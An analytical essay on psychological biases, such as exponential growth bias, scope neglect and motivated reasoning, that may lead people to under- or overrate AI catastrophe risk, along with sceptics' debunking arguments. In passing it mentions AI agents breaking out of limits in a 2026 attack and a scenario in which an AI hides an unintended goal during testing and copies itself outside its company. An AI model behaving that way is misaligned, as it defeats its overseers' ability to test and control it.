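Researchers could separate these effects with an experiment that asks AI experts for the probability of a catastrophe. They would randomly assign each expert to answer either anonymously or under their own name. If the anonymous group averaged 15% and the named group 10%, reputation would be lowering public estimates by about five points. If the named group gave the higher figure, reputation would be raising them. Individual answers vary a lot, so with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the experiment would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference.

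Some experts might not trust a promise of anonymity, a problem that a list experiment avoids. Half of the participants see three harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same three and a fourth, such as "AI is more than 10% likely to cause human extinction". If the first half agree with 1.4 statements on average and the second half with 1.7, about 30% agree with the fourth, although nobody has revealed an individual opinion. Comparing that figure with the share who agree when asked openly would show how many hide their view.

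Nobody seems to have published either experiment on AI researchers. The closest evidence is a contrast between what they say in surveys and what they say in public. In a mid-2022 survey of researchers who had recently published at two leading conferences, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. The field's public discussion at the time was much calmer than those answers. But only about 17% of those surveyed responded, and the researchers speaking in public may have been different people with different views.

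A critic of this comparison also doubts that most researchers have a settled probability in mind. He thinks many distrust abstract arguments that lack direct evidence, so they will give a number if asked but don't treat extinction as a real possibility in the rest of their work. The experiments could fail to detect this, because a researcher with no settled opinion might give the same hasty answer with or without her name on it.

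Asking researchers to guess their colleagues' answers would test for pluralistic ignorance. If they guessed on average that 10% of colleagues put the risk above one in ten, and 48% actually did, researchers' silence would be causing them to underestimate how common that view is. Publishing the result might also change behaviour, since people who had kept quiet because they thought they were alone would learn that they weren't.

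To test whether researchers speak more freely about AI risk after leaving an AI company, someone could compare their statements from the year before and the year after they left with those of colleagues who stayed and saw the same new evidence. Hinton's departure from Google is a single case, and his expectations about AI were changing at the same time, so the test would need a few dozen departures.

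## Which other habits of mind could make people underrate AI risk?

Laypeople, like experts, can take other people's silence as a sign that there is no danger. In a 1969 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep under the door of a room where a volunteer was sitting. When volunteers were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did when they were with two accomplices who ignored it. Yudkowsky (2008) suggests that this effect, called pluralistic ignorance, may also lead people to ignore a danger to all of humanity.

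The smoke experiment is one of dozens in his chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, the 2006 draft of the chapter, explains that people rely on heuristics, mental shortcuts that usually give a good answer quickly but go wrong in predictable ways. Nearly all his evidence comes from topics other than AI, such as floods, nuclear power and dying birds.

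Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, drafted a shorter list about AI in 2018 for a long report on AI and human survival. A prospective co-author asked him to cut it, fearing that AI researchers wouldn't know the psychology. Critch published it years later as *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*. Many famous psychology experiments had by then failed when other laboratories repeated them, so he chose biases that he thought had held up. For several, he cites meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies and are better evidence than single experiments. But the ones he cites date from 1989 to 2007, before psychologists began to recheck old findings systematically. If failed experiments went unpublished, the meta-analyses will overstate the effects.

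### Straight lines and doublings

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to treat growth by a constant percentage as if it were growth by a constant amount. The "intuitive linear" view of progress that Kurzweil complains about is a version of it. In the best-known experiments, which Wagenaar and Sagaria published in 1975, people saw a short series of numbers and predicted a later one by intuition. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) gives the example of an index with values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years. If it keeps growing at the same rate, it will reach 22,026 five years later. In the 1975 study, 90% of participants gave less than half the correct value.

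Wagenaar and Sagaria described the error with a formula. If a quantity grows by a factor of eᵇ each year, people answer as if it grew by a factor of αeᵝᵇ. Here α is about 1 and β, for most people, is about 0.2, so they use only about a fifth of the true exponent. For the index above, b is 1, so someone with these values would predict about 400. When people see a graph instead of numbers, β falls to about 0.04, and the prediction would be about 180.

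The same error would matter a great deal for AI. Suppose AI systems can now do tasks that take a person eight hours, up from one hour a year ago. The length of the tasks they can do has then doubled every four months. The table compares three forecasts.

| Years from now | Doubling every four months | Straight line from the past year | A fifth of the true exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 hours | 15 hours | 12 hours |
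| 2 | 512 hours | 22 hours | 18 hours |
| 3 | 4,096 hours | 29 hours | 28 hours |

After three years, the doubling trend reaches tasks that take a person about two years of full-time work, while the two intuitive forecasts reach only tasks that take less than four working days.

Later experiments support this bias better than any of the others discussed here, and many of them concerned the COVID-19 pandemic. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans in March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average. Conservatives made a larger error than liberals, so the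 errors probably reflected politics as well as poor arithmetic.

Lammers and colleagues then tried to correct the mistake. In one study, half the participants read three sentences explaining that the number of cases doubled every three days. In another, everyone knew the doubling time, but half the participants worked out the next 15 days in steps of three days, and their final estimates were 173% higher than those of participants who guessed in one go. Both corrections also increased support for social distancing, though the statistical evidence for that was only moderately strong. Earlier researchers had found the bias very hard to correct. Lammers and colleagues suspect that people paid more attention this time because the threat was personal.

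The wording used to describe growth also affects how much people underestimate it. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele asked 227 students how far a disease would spread in a month. Some were told that cases grew by 26% a day. Of this group, 90% showed the bias, and the group's median answer was 15,000, when the correct answer was about a million. Others were told that cases doubled every three days, which is nearly the same rate. In that group, 67% showed the bias, and the median answer was 256,000. Both groups did even worse when estimating how many cases slower growth would prevent. If people make the same mistake about AI, they will also underrate the effect of slowing it down. In the example above, a doubling time of eight months instead of four would reduce the three-year figure from 4,096 hours to about 180.

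Showing people more past data doesn't seem to help them predict exponential growth, according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, found that people's estimates were much more accurate with a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth is a straight line. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that those who knew more mathematics made smaller errors when the data were noisy. Timmers and Wagenaar found that people do better with shrinking numbers than with growing ones. About a quarter of 35 students continued a falling series correctly. People might therefore understand AI progress better if they were told that the computing power needed for a given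 ability falls by two-thirds each year.

Given these results, people who judge AI by intuition will probably underestimate the effect of a few more years of exponential growth. They would then misjudge when powerful AI will arrive, but this has no direct bearing on whether such AI would be dangerous. The error matters less for specialists, who calculate their forecasts and usually plot them on a logarithmic scale.

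A bigger problem with applying the experiments to AI is that nobody can promise AI's growth will continue. Timmers and Wagenaar told their students to assume that nothing would stop the trend, so their question had a correct answer. A person who expects AI to handle 15-hour tasks next year may be extending a straight line without thinking, or may believe, like Modis, that growth is about to level off. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) cites the bias as a reason people fail to see where AI is heading. That is plausible for many people, but a low forecast alone doesn't show that the forecaster is biased.

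### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

People may predict the future of AI correctly and still underrate the stakes because of scope neglect, the tendency to value a problem much the same whether it is large or small. In the standard example, a 1993 study, William Desvousges and colleagues told people that migrating birds were drowning in uncovered oil ponds and that nets could save them. One group heard that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The groups were willing to pay an average of $80, $78 and $88 respectively, so a hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the amount by 10%.

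Other researchers have found the same pattern with different goods. Yudkowsky reports that residents of four western American states would pay only 28% more to protect 57 wilderness areas than to protect one. The pattern also appears when lives are at stake. When researchers in one study raised the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water about 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, the amount people would pay to remove it only quadrupled, from $3.78 to $15.23. Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues (2022), in *Large numbers cause magnitude neglect*, ran four studies on government spending and found that people have trouble with the difference between millions and billions.

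The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues explain the result of the bird study by saying that people picture a single exhausted bird with oil on its feathers and decide how much to pay based on how that image makes them feel. If they are right, people may feel about equally alarmed by an AI disaster that could kill eight million people and one that could kill eight billion. But there are other explanations, such as limited budgets. A family with $80 to spare for the environment will offer $80 however many birds are at stake, whether or not they understand the number. Asking people what their government should spend would partly avoid this problem, since a government's budget is much larger.

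Scope neglect can also increase concern. In the water study, people offered about 150 times as much per unit of risk when the risk was tiny. Critch accepts that people who are insensitive to scale may overestimate a danger as easily as underestimate it. Someone who reacts the same way to a 0.1% and a 10% chance of catastrophe will worry too much if the true chance is 0.1% and too little if it is 10%.

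Yudkowsky also thinks considering extinction puts people in a different frame of mind. He has heard people who would never hurt a child say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. He thinks the phrase "end of the world" reminds people of myths and films, where expertise is unnecessary and a sad ending is a matter of taste. He admits this is only his own observation.

### Disasters nobody remembers

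People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. In a 1978 study, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how often various causes of death occurred. Respondents thought that accidents killed as many people as disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many. They also thought murder was more common than death from diabetes. A follow-up study found that these errors correlated strongly with which deaths two newspapers reported (0.85 and 0.89). The newspapers may not have caused all the errors, since readers and editors may find the same deaths interesting.

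Yudkowsky thinks people tend to underestimate the risk of human extinction because no one can remember one. But humans have survived for some 300,000 years, which is real evidence that natural events that would wipe them out are rare. AI has existed for very little of that time, so our survival is much weaker evidence about the risk from AI than about the risk from asteroids.

Research on floods suggests that people underrate disasters worse than those they have experienced. People who live on flood plains often refuse insurance even when the government subsidises it heavily. The geographer Robert Kates concluded in 1962 that they were "prisoners of their experience", and that the worst recent flood set an upper limit on the losses they thought worth worrying about. Dams and levees can make this worse. They stop the small floods, so people feel safe and take fewer precautions, and the rare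 large flood then does so much more damage that average yearly losses rise.

AI incidents could mislead people in the same way. After the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, AI systems that break out of their limits are no longer hard to imagine, but people who read about it may now think a hacked company is the worst that could happen. Better safeguards could also prevent minor incidents without preventing a major one, as levees do with floods. These analogies could fail, since engineers have often learned from small accidents how to prevent large ones, and some people became more worried after the attack.

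The availability heuristic can also make AI seem more dangerous than it is. Nobody has seen a real AI catastrophe, but millions have watched a fictional one in *The Terminator*, and Yudkowsky complains that journalists cite the film as if it were a historical case. So it is hard to predict whether the heuristic makes the average person underrate or overrate AI risk.

### Why developers might trust their own systems

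Critch worries mainly about the people who build AI. He imagines a team that has built a system nobody could stop once it was running. The team would have to rely on intuition because there is no established science for recognising the danger, and he names several biases that could reassure them.

One such habit is optimism bias, the tendency to think that misfortunes such as cancer, divorce or a car crash are less likely to happen to oneself than to other people. Critch cites two meta-analyses of it. But most people in a group can be right to say that their risk is below average. Suppose that 5 people in 100 have a 60% chance of getting a disease and the other 95 have a 2% chance. The average risk is 4.9%, so those 95 are all below it. Studies that only ask people to compare themselves with others can therefore seem to show optimism bias even when the answers are accurate.

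Students make a clearer error when they predict how long their own work will take. Roger Buehler and colleagues asked psychology students near the end of a year-long project when they expected to hand in their theses, and when they would if everything went as badly as it could. The students took 55 days on average, 22 days longer than they had expected and a week longer than their worst-case estimate. In another study, only 45% of students finished by the date they had been 99% sure of meeting.

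Optimism bias is the belief that one is safer than one's peers, and nobody is safer than their peers if everyone dies. So Critch's argument that the bias clearly applies to extinction, because the developers would die too, doesn't quite follow. The bias fits better with his other suggestion, that developers may think their own system is safer than their competitors' systems. If every company believes this, each has a reason to race ahead of the others for the sake of safety. The results on deadlines also apply fairly directly, since a team that plans to finish its safety work before launch will probably need longer than it thinks.

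The illusion of control is the belief that one's actions make success more likely than they do. In a 1975 study, the psychologist Ellen Langer sold office workers lottery tickets for a dollar and later asked what price they would sell them for. Those who had chosen their ticket wanted $8.67 on average, and those who had been given one wanted $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. Critch cites a meta-analysis of 53 experiments on the illusion.

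Unlike lottery players, who have no control over the result, engineers can test their software, restrict it and cut the power. An illusion of control would lead them to overestimate how well those measures work. OpenAI did wrongly believe that it had isolated its agents before the Hugging Face attack, but one failure isn't enough to reveal a bias. A company that correctly thinks its barriers have a 95% chance of holding will still see them fail one time in twenty. To detect the illusion, someone would have to compare many such estimates with what happened.

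Critch also names escalation of commitment, better known as the sunk cost fallacy, which means putting more into a failing project because of what one has already put in. In Barry Staw's experiments in the 1970s, business students split research money between a company's divisions. They gave more to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves than when somebody else had. Critch cites two reviews of later research and a study from 2000 which suggests that software teams are especially prone to the fallacy. He fears that a team with a powerful but unsafe design would keep trying to repair it when the team should start again.

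AI companies have spent enormous sums on their current methods, so the pressure to continue must be strong, but continuing can be rational. The owner of a finished data centre only has to ask whether future income will exceed future costs, and it may well. OpenAI's decision in autumn 2026 to hold back its latest model also shows that companies can stop. Escalation of commitment is more likely to affect smaller choices that outsiders never see, such as whether to patch or abandon a training method that has started to produce cheating.

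### When a career depends on AI

People who work on AI also have reasons to want it to be safe. In motivated reasoning, people look for arguments for the conclusion they want to reach. Yudkowsky, borrowing from the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, says that people ask whether the evidence allows them to believe a claim they like, but whether it forces them to believe one they dislike. A researcher who hears that AI might cause a catastrophe can nearly always say that the evidence doesn't force her to believe it, because evidence about an unprecedented event never forces anyone to believe in it.

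Charles Taber and Milton Lodge tested motivated reasoning in 2000 with students who had opinions about gun control and affirmative action. The students put more effort into attacking arguments they disagreed with than arguments they agreed with, and a balanced set of arguments made their views more extreme. These effects were stronger in students who knew most about politics, apparently because they could think of more objections. Later experiments on other political topics have often failed to find that people's views become more extreme, so that finding is less certain. If the other findings apply to AI, expertise won't protect researchers from motivated reasoning and may help them find reasons to dismiss a danger.

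Yampolskiy thinks people who work on AI have an obvious conflict of interest, because their income, funding, prestige and share options depend on AI developing without restrictions. He compares the industry with tobacco companies, which assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and with oil companies that denied climate change. The comparison is imperfect because the oil companies, as he says himself, knew better and were deceiving other people, whereas someone engaged in motivated reasoning deceives herself. He also quotes the risk researcher Seth Baum, who suggests that superintelligence threatens people's sense of their own worth, since it is hard to feel capable when a machine may soon replace you. That motive would also affect people with no financial stake in AI.

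People may underrate a technology's risks simply because they like it. When they have a good feeling about something, they tend to judge its benefits as high and its risks as low. Melissa Finucane and colleagues showed this in 2000 by giving people information about only the risks or only the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. Those who read that the benefits were high also lowered their estimate of the risks, although they had learned nothing about the risks. The effect was stronger when they had to answer quickly. Yudkowsky recalls that AI once gave him no anxiety because he expected more good from it than from any other technology. Critch adds the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things because they keep encountering them. A meta-analysis of 208 experiments found this effect reliable. It may influence developers, who spend months with a system before they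 decide whether to release it.

Self-interest alone doesn't explain what AI researchers say about safety. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. This is weaker evidence than support for a pause would be, because respondents give up little by supporting the research and some of them might receive the money. But researchers who had convinced themselves there was no danger would be unlikely to ask for more work on it. Amodei also publicly estimates the danger as high, although he runs one of the richest AI companies.

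Nearly all of these accusations can also be made against people who worry about AI risk. People who work in AI safety, for example, have careers that depend on the danger. Yudkowsky warns that every uncomfortable truth will look like the product of some bias. He says people should show that an opponent has the facts wrong before accusing them of a psychological error, because the psychology doesn't matter if the facts are right.

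### "It sounds like science fiction"

The absurdity heuristic is the habit of rejecting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. It leads many people to dismiss AI risk before they consider the facts. It is less well established than the biases above. Yudkowsky's chapter describes no experiment on it, and comes closest when discussing fiction and people who can't imagine a flood because they have never seen one. The heuristic differs from credibility bias, which is about what other people will think, because someone can find a claim absurd even when alone.

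This reaction is partly sound. Most predictions of sudden and total change have been wrong, and nobody has time to examine them all. If one in fifty such predictions comes true, a person who hears a new one and knows nothing else about it should give it a 2% chance. Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence has the same basis.

But the 2% is only a starting point. Suppose the person then learns something that is 20 times as likely if the prediction is true as if it is false. The odds were 1 to 49 and are now 20 to 49, so the probability is 29%. Someone who still says 2% has ignored the evidence. Refusing to look at any evidence because 2% is so low is a bigger mistake, since even a 2% chance of a serious enough danger would justify an afternoon's reading. The 2% figure is also debatable, because strange predictions that came true, like Szilard's, are easier to remember than those that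 failed.

Detailed stories deserve the same suspicion as long chains of events, but people often find the details convincing. At a forecasting congress in the early 1980s, one group of professional analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen and that Russia would also invade Poland. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. Readers are therefore right to doubt a scenario in which a particular company builds a particular machine that escapes in a particular month, but this isn't a reason to doubt the general claim that people might lose control of AI in some way. People tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several possible events will happen. If there were seven independent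 ways to lose control, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 52%.

Resemblance to a film is a poor test of whether a claim is true. Film-makers choose stories because they are exciting, and their subjects include space travel and pandemics, which are real, as well as time machines, which are not. What sounds like fiction also changes quickly. In 2015, a story about 700 AI agents secretly working together to break into another company would have sounded like a film.

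Dismissing a danger as absurd implies great confidence, and people who are very confident tend to be wrong more often than they expect. In a 1977 study, people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of a million to one or higher, they were right only 90% of the time. Proponents have been overconfident too. Yudkowsky once said there was a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year, but by 2008 he called that statement "complete gibberish".

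### What people believe about AI

Evidence about people's beliefs about AI is much thinner than the laboratory evidence. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that there was no experimental research yet on the psychology of existential risks, and that there should be. Recent surveys have asked how worried people are about AI, but knowing that people are calm doesn't explain why they are.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were also the least worried. The absurdity heuristic could explain this, but so could the self-selection Carlsmith described: people who are already worried are more likely to study AI safety. The survey doesn't show whether the cause is bias or a lack of information.

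*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) comes closer to an experiment. In it, 89 people estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe before and after an event at Harvard. The average estimate rose by 6 percentage points. Most people (54) didn't change their answer, but 29 raised it and only 6 lowered it. Among the 15 who knew a little about the subject beforehand, the average rise was 12 points.

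Before the event, familiarity with the subject had no significant relationship to a person's estimate of the danger. If people had been dismissing the danger because they didn't know the arguments, we would expect the least informed to have started with the lowest estimates. Afterwards, those who knew least gave higher estimates than those who knew most. These results don't match the survey of experts, perhaps because people who attend such an event are already curious about the danger. There was also no comparison group that heard a talk on something else, so we can't rule out that some participants gave the answer they thought the organisers wanted. Even if the arguments did change people's estimates, that wouldn't show that they had been biased, because new arguments can change an unbiased person's mind too.

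None of these surveys measured exponential growth bias, scope neglect or the other biases, so the claim that these biases make people underrate AI risk is inferred from research on other subjects. Researchers could test exponential growth bias, which has the strongest laboratory record, by adapting the third study by Lammers and colleagues. They would tell all participants that the length of task AI can do has doubled every four months. Half would then estimate the length in three years directly, and the other half would work it out one doubling at a time. If the second group gave much higher estimates and also became more worried, exponential growth bias would be holding down concern about AI. If only their estimates rose, people who are calm about AI would have some other reason for being calm.

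## Could bias, faith or money be inflating the fear instead?

Sceptics also offer psychological explanations, saying people fear AI because technology has replaced religion in their lives, because they have seen too many films, or because somebody profits from the fear. These are debunking arguments, meant to show that a belief is unreliable by pointing to what causes people to hold it. Critch's list in *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk* supports a debunking argument in the other direction, since it gives reasons why developers might be too calm.

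### The rapture of the nerds

In Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.* (2014), the journalist Erik Sofge calls the singularity "the rapture for nerds", referring to some evangelical Christians' belief that God will take the faithful up to heaven. He compares Vinge to a prophet because Vinge gave a date for the end of the human era and cited other people's science fiction as a preacher cites scripture. He adds that believers ignore earlier prophets' missed deadlines. The theologian William Grassie, quoted by CTNS, a centre for theology and science, calls the movement "a kind of secular religion". The author Adam Becker, interviewed in *More Everything Forever, MORE MORE MORE!*, sees the singularity, mind uploading and space colonies as parts of one promise of salvation through technology.

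Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, developed the comparison in more detail in *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008). He identifies three features of early Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world: alienation from the world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the expectation of living there in purified bodies. He finds all three in popular books on robotics and AI, whose writers are frustrated by the body's limits and look forward to a virtual world where people who have copied their minds into machines will live forever.

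Geraci also borrows an explanation from the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge, who argued that people invented gods because they wanted things, such as immortality, that no human could give them. Someone who stops believing in gods may still want to live forever, and may look to science instead. Geraci accepts that nobody can prove this theory, and he takes no position on whether the promises of religion or science will come true.

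The three features describe Kurzweil well, but not most people who fear AI. Bengio, for example, was happy with his work before he became worried. A longing for immortality should also make people expect a beneficial singularity soon, so it explains Kurzweil's hopes much better than it explains Alexander's estimate that AI may well kill everyone.

In *The AI Apocalypse*, Ruby Thelot (2026) also tries to explain the fear, by fitting it to a pattern with six stages: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to human survival, a rescue, and a utopia. In the AI version, mass unemployment is the suffering and the researcher who makes AI safe is the rescuer. Thelot infers from this likeness that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties.

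That doesn't follow, because the pattern also fits real dangers. Chemists warned that ordinary products were destroying the ozone layer, the damage grew, governments agreed on a treaty, and the layer began to recover. Thelot herself mentions scientists who divert an asteroid as an example of the rescue, and asteroids do hit the Earth. Anyone who describes a large danger and hopes to survive it will tell roughly this kind of story.

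The French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia argues against the idea of the singularity in his book *Le mythe de la Singularité* (2017). Ben-Ari (2017), in *The pseudo-scientific vision of the evolution reviewed by the preachers of Artificial Intelligence*, praises the book's parallel between the singularity and the monotheistic religions, with their faith in a better world. Ben-Ari also makes a more useful objection, that forecasts of ever longer lives ignore war, famine and global warming. That would be a good objection even if no forecaster had a religious motive.

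Ramez Naam makes a narrower charge in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, his debate with the futurist George Dvorsky. Both agree that machines could in principle become more intelligent than people. But Naam complains that "singularity" has an aura of religion, and that people offer it as the answer to poverty, climate change and their own health. Dvorsky, who expects an intelligence explosion, replies that it is time to retire the word. Naam's charge is fair, but it is a complaint about careless reasoning, which people can answer by saying exactly what they expect machines to do.

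### What science fiction leaves out

Sofge noticed that stories about intelligent machines nearly always skip the moment when the machine becomes intelligent. In Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981), a security program that the government forgot to delete slowly grows into a mind. In the film *Colossus* (1970), two defence computers become intelligent within minutes of exchanging data. In *The Terminator*, the only explanation is that the military system "got smart". People who grew up on such stories may assume that intelligence simply appears once computers are fast enough.

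This was a reasonable criticism of forecasts based on processor speeds. It has less force now that engineers can describe how they train a model and measure what it learns at each stage. Sofge also quoted Naam's remark that AI was not moving towards general intelligence and that engineers were only building better specialised systems. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 and could do nothing else, fitted that description. But by 2026 a single model could write software, prove theorems and work out the rules of an unfamiliar game.

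The artist and researcher Dejan Grba argues in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) that fiction has shaped the field itself. He says that generations of engineers took ideas from writers such as Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, and that some of these ideas became canonical whether or not they were any good. He adds that in many stories about superintelligence, we could replace that word with "magic" or "deity" without changing the meaning. This is a good test. Some of Kurzweil's passages about transcendent servants would fail it, but OpenAI's figures for how many research tasks its agents complete would pass, because the substitution would change their meaning.

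Grba is less fair to Bostrom when he says that Bostrom never explains how a superintelligence would arise. Bostrom suggested several ways, though Thorstad showed that some of them were weak. Grba also brings up Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist who was sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud, but that fraud isn't evidence about what machines will do. Grba's worry about remedies is more serious. Bostrom once described a system in which everyone would wear cameras and microphones, and officers could order immediate action against anyone about to cause a catastrophe. If the fear of AI is exaggerated, people might accept such a system for no good reason.

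### Stories with too many steps

The analysts who gave the more detailed story about Russia and Poland the higher probability committed the conjunction fallacy, which Vision of Earth's *Know yourself* lists among the mistakes particularly relevant to the study of existential risks. Sceptics think it inflates estimates of AI risk. Consider a scenario with five steps:

1. A company builds AI that can do all of its research.
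2. The AI acquires a goal that nobody intended.
3. It hides this goal during testing.
4. It copies itself to computers outside the company.
5. People fail to stop it.

If each of five steps has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A reader who finds every step likely may wrongly conclude that the whole story is likely too.

Proponents reply that many routes may lead to disaster. If a second route, independent of the first, also has a 33% chance, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is about 55%. But routes to an AI catastrophe are rarely independent. Most require very capable AI, for example, so those routes would all fail if nobody could build it. If the two routes share their first three steps, the combined chance is only about 45%. The reply is correct, but people who list a dozen routes to disaster have to consider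 how many depend on the same assumptions.

Breaking an argument into steps can also make an estimate too low. Few people like to say that anything is 99% certain, so they may give 90% to a step that deserves more. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to about 35%, while ten at 99% multiply to about 90%. A story in which AI turns out well can have just as many steps. Researchers have to find a way to make AI safe, companies have to use it, and governments have to keep unsafe versions away from criminals.

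### Who studies the danger

The self-selection that Carlsmith described could have a large effect. If 80 out of 100 people put the risk at 2% and the other 20 put it at 30%, their average is 7.6%. If the worried 20 are also ten times as likely to go into AI safety, 71% of the people in the field will be worried, and the field's average will be 22%, almost three times the average of the whole group.

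Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the field's dominant approach rests on values most people don't share, such as the belief that humanity should enhance itself through technology, and that the field's aims suit the wealthy elites who help create the dangers. Grba, drawing on their earlier work, describes most of the field's scholars as white men from rich Western countries. He also reports that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gets much of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave about $413 million for research on AI risk between 2012 and 2024. People who depend on such grants have a reason not to conclude that the risk is small.

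In a small field, people also defer to one another. Suppose individual estimates typically miss by 15 percentage points. The average of 50 independent estimates would typically miss by about 2 points. But if 45 of the 50 people copied the other five, the average would miss by nearly 7 points, even though it would look like the opinion of 50 experts. Deference spreads the errors of the most respected people, whether their estimates are too high or too low, and sceptics defer to famous sceptics in the same way.

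These effects are good reasons not to treat the average estimate of AI safety researchers as neutral, but they can't explain all of the concern. In the mid-2022 survey of AI researchers, nearly half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and most of these people had not chosen safety as a career. Worried researchers may have been more likely to answer, but even if nobody who ignored the survey was worried, the share among everyone invited would still be around 8%.

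### Sleepwalking into disaster

Another proposed bias would make people too pessimistic. The philosopher Stefan Schubert argues in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016) that when we predict the future, we underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster they can see coming. Marx, for instance, expected the ruling classes to do too little to avert a revolution. Schubert calls this sleepwalk bias because the forecaster imagines everyone else sleepwalking into the disaster.

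He gives two causes. The first is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. The second is that people confuse predictions with warnings. Speakers shift from "this will happen unless we act" to "this will happen", partly because the prediction gets more attention.

A prediction can even make itself false. Suppose that a disaster has a 60% chance if the government does nothing and a 10% chance if it acts, and that it will act only if experts put the chance at 50% or more. A forecast of 60% would lead the government to act, lowering the chance to 10%, while a forecast of 10% would leave the chance at 60%. No single figure would be accurate. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional forecasts, which in this case would correctly be "60% if you do nothing, 10% if you act". Few published estimates of AI risk come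 with a stated assumption about what people will do, so readers can't tell how far sleepwalk bias has affected them.

Nobody has collected a fair sample of past warnings to see how often people acted in time. Readers of Schubert's post pointed out that many fisheries collapsed and climate change continued despite many warnings. People are more likely to act when they can see a danger early and have the means to stop it. AI companies tightened their controls after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, as Schubert would expect, but only after the victim had noticed it. Schubert thinks his argument is one reason to be somewhat less worried, but he warns against relaxing because of it, since optimistic predictions can also be self-defeating.

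### Who gains from the fear

Many people suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful. Ganascia compares those who raise the alarm to a firefighter who starts fires. On this view, a company that warns about its own creations looks responsible and makes itself indispensable. Grba adds that the leading companies say they can't be sure all their competitors will build AI safely, so they want governments to license only firms with strong internal controls, by which they mean themselves. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that stories about superintelligence are deliberately used for political ends, and that governments now devote much of their effort to speculative future systems.

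Companies have a financial motive to encourage fear of AI, and they may make use of it, but that motive can't explain where the fear came from. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang had treated the fear as a product of Silicon Valley. Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that the theory came from Bostrom, a professor at Oxford, and Yudkowsky, and that Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before any technology tycoon did. Good had warned of human extermination in 1959, when there was no AI industry to promote.

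Warning that a product is dangerous is also an odd way to advertise it. In the 1880s Thomas Edison tried to frighten Americans about alternating current, and even arranged for animals to be electrocuted in public, but he was attacking what his rival George Westinghouse sold. AI companies warn about the kind of product they sell themselves. Such warnings might convince investors that the technology is powerful, but they might also make customers, insurers and regulators wary. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Congress in 2024 that people in policy circles often treat talk of AGI as a marketing ploy, while the companies' scientists and engineers pursue it as a serious goal.

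The rules a company supports are better evidence of its motives than its speeches. A company that wanted only to shut out competitors would back licences that small firms can't afford and oppose rules that bind its own most advanced models. Some of the measures Noema describes would burden the large developers that supposedly benefit from the fear, by making them give the government technical information and show that their models stay within safety limits.

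### Who gains from calm

Companies can also profit by denying a danger. In the 1950s tobacco companies faced evidence that smoking causes cancer. They could delay regulation without proving that cigarettes were safe, by persuading politicians and the public that the science was unsettled. Oil and chemical companies later did the same. Scholars call this politicised scepticism, meaning doubt expressed for some purpose other than understanding the subject better.

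AI would suit this strategy even better than tobacco did. Many of the people who understand AI best work for the companies that sell it, whereas tobacco growers didn't carry out the research on lung cancer. Nobody can safely test a superintelligence the way climate scientists can test the basic physics of greenhouse gases in a laboratory. Some of the AI companies also own the search engines and social networks where people get their news.

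As of 2018, there was little sign that this had happened. The companies had run no advertising campaigns against the idea of dangerous AI, and much of the argument took place in academic journals. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company had both dismissed the fears. This suited their businesses, but they may have been sincere. A survey of 45 projects trying to build AGI found only two that dismissed the risks. This evidence is now old, and the companies have far more to lose from regulation than they did then.

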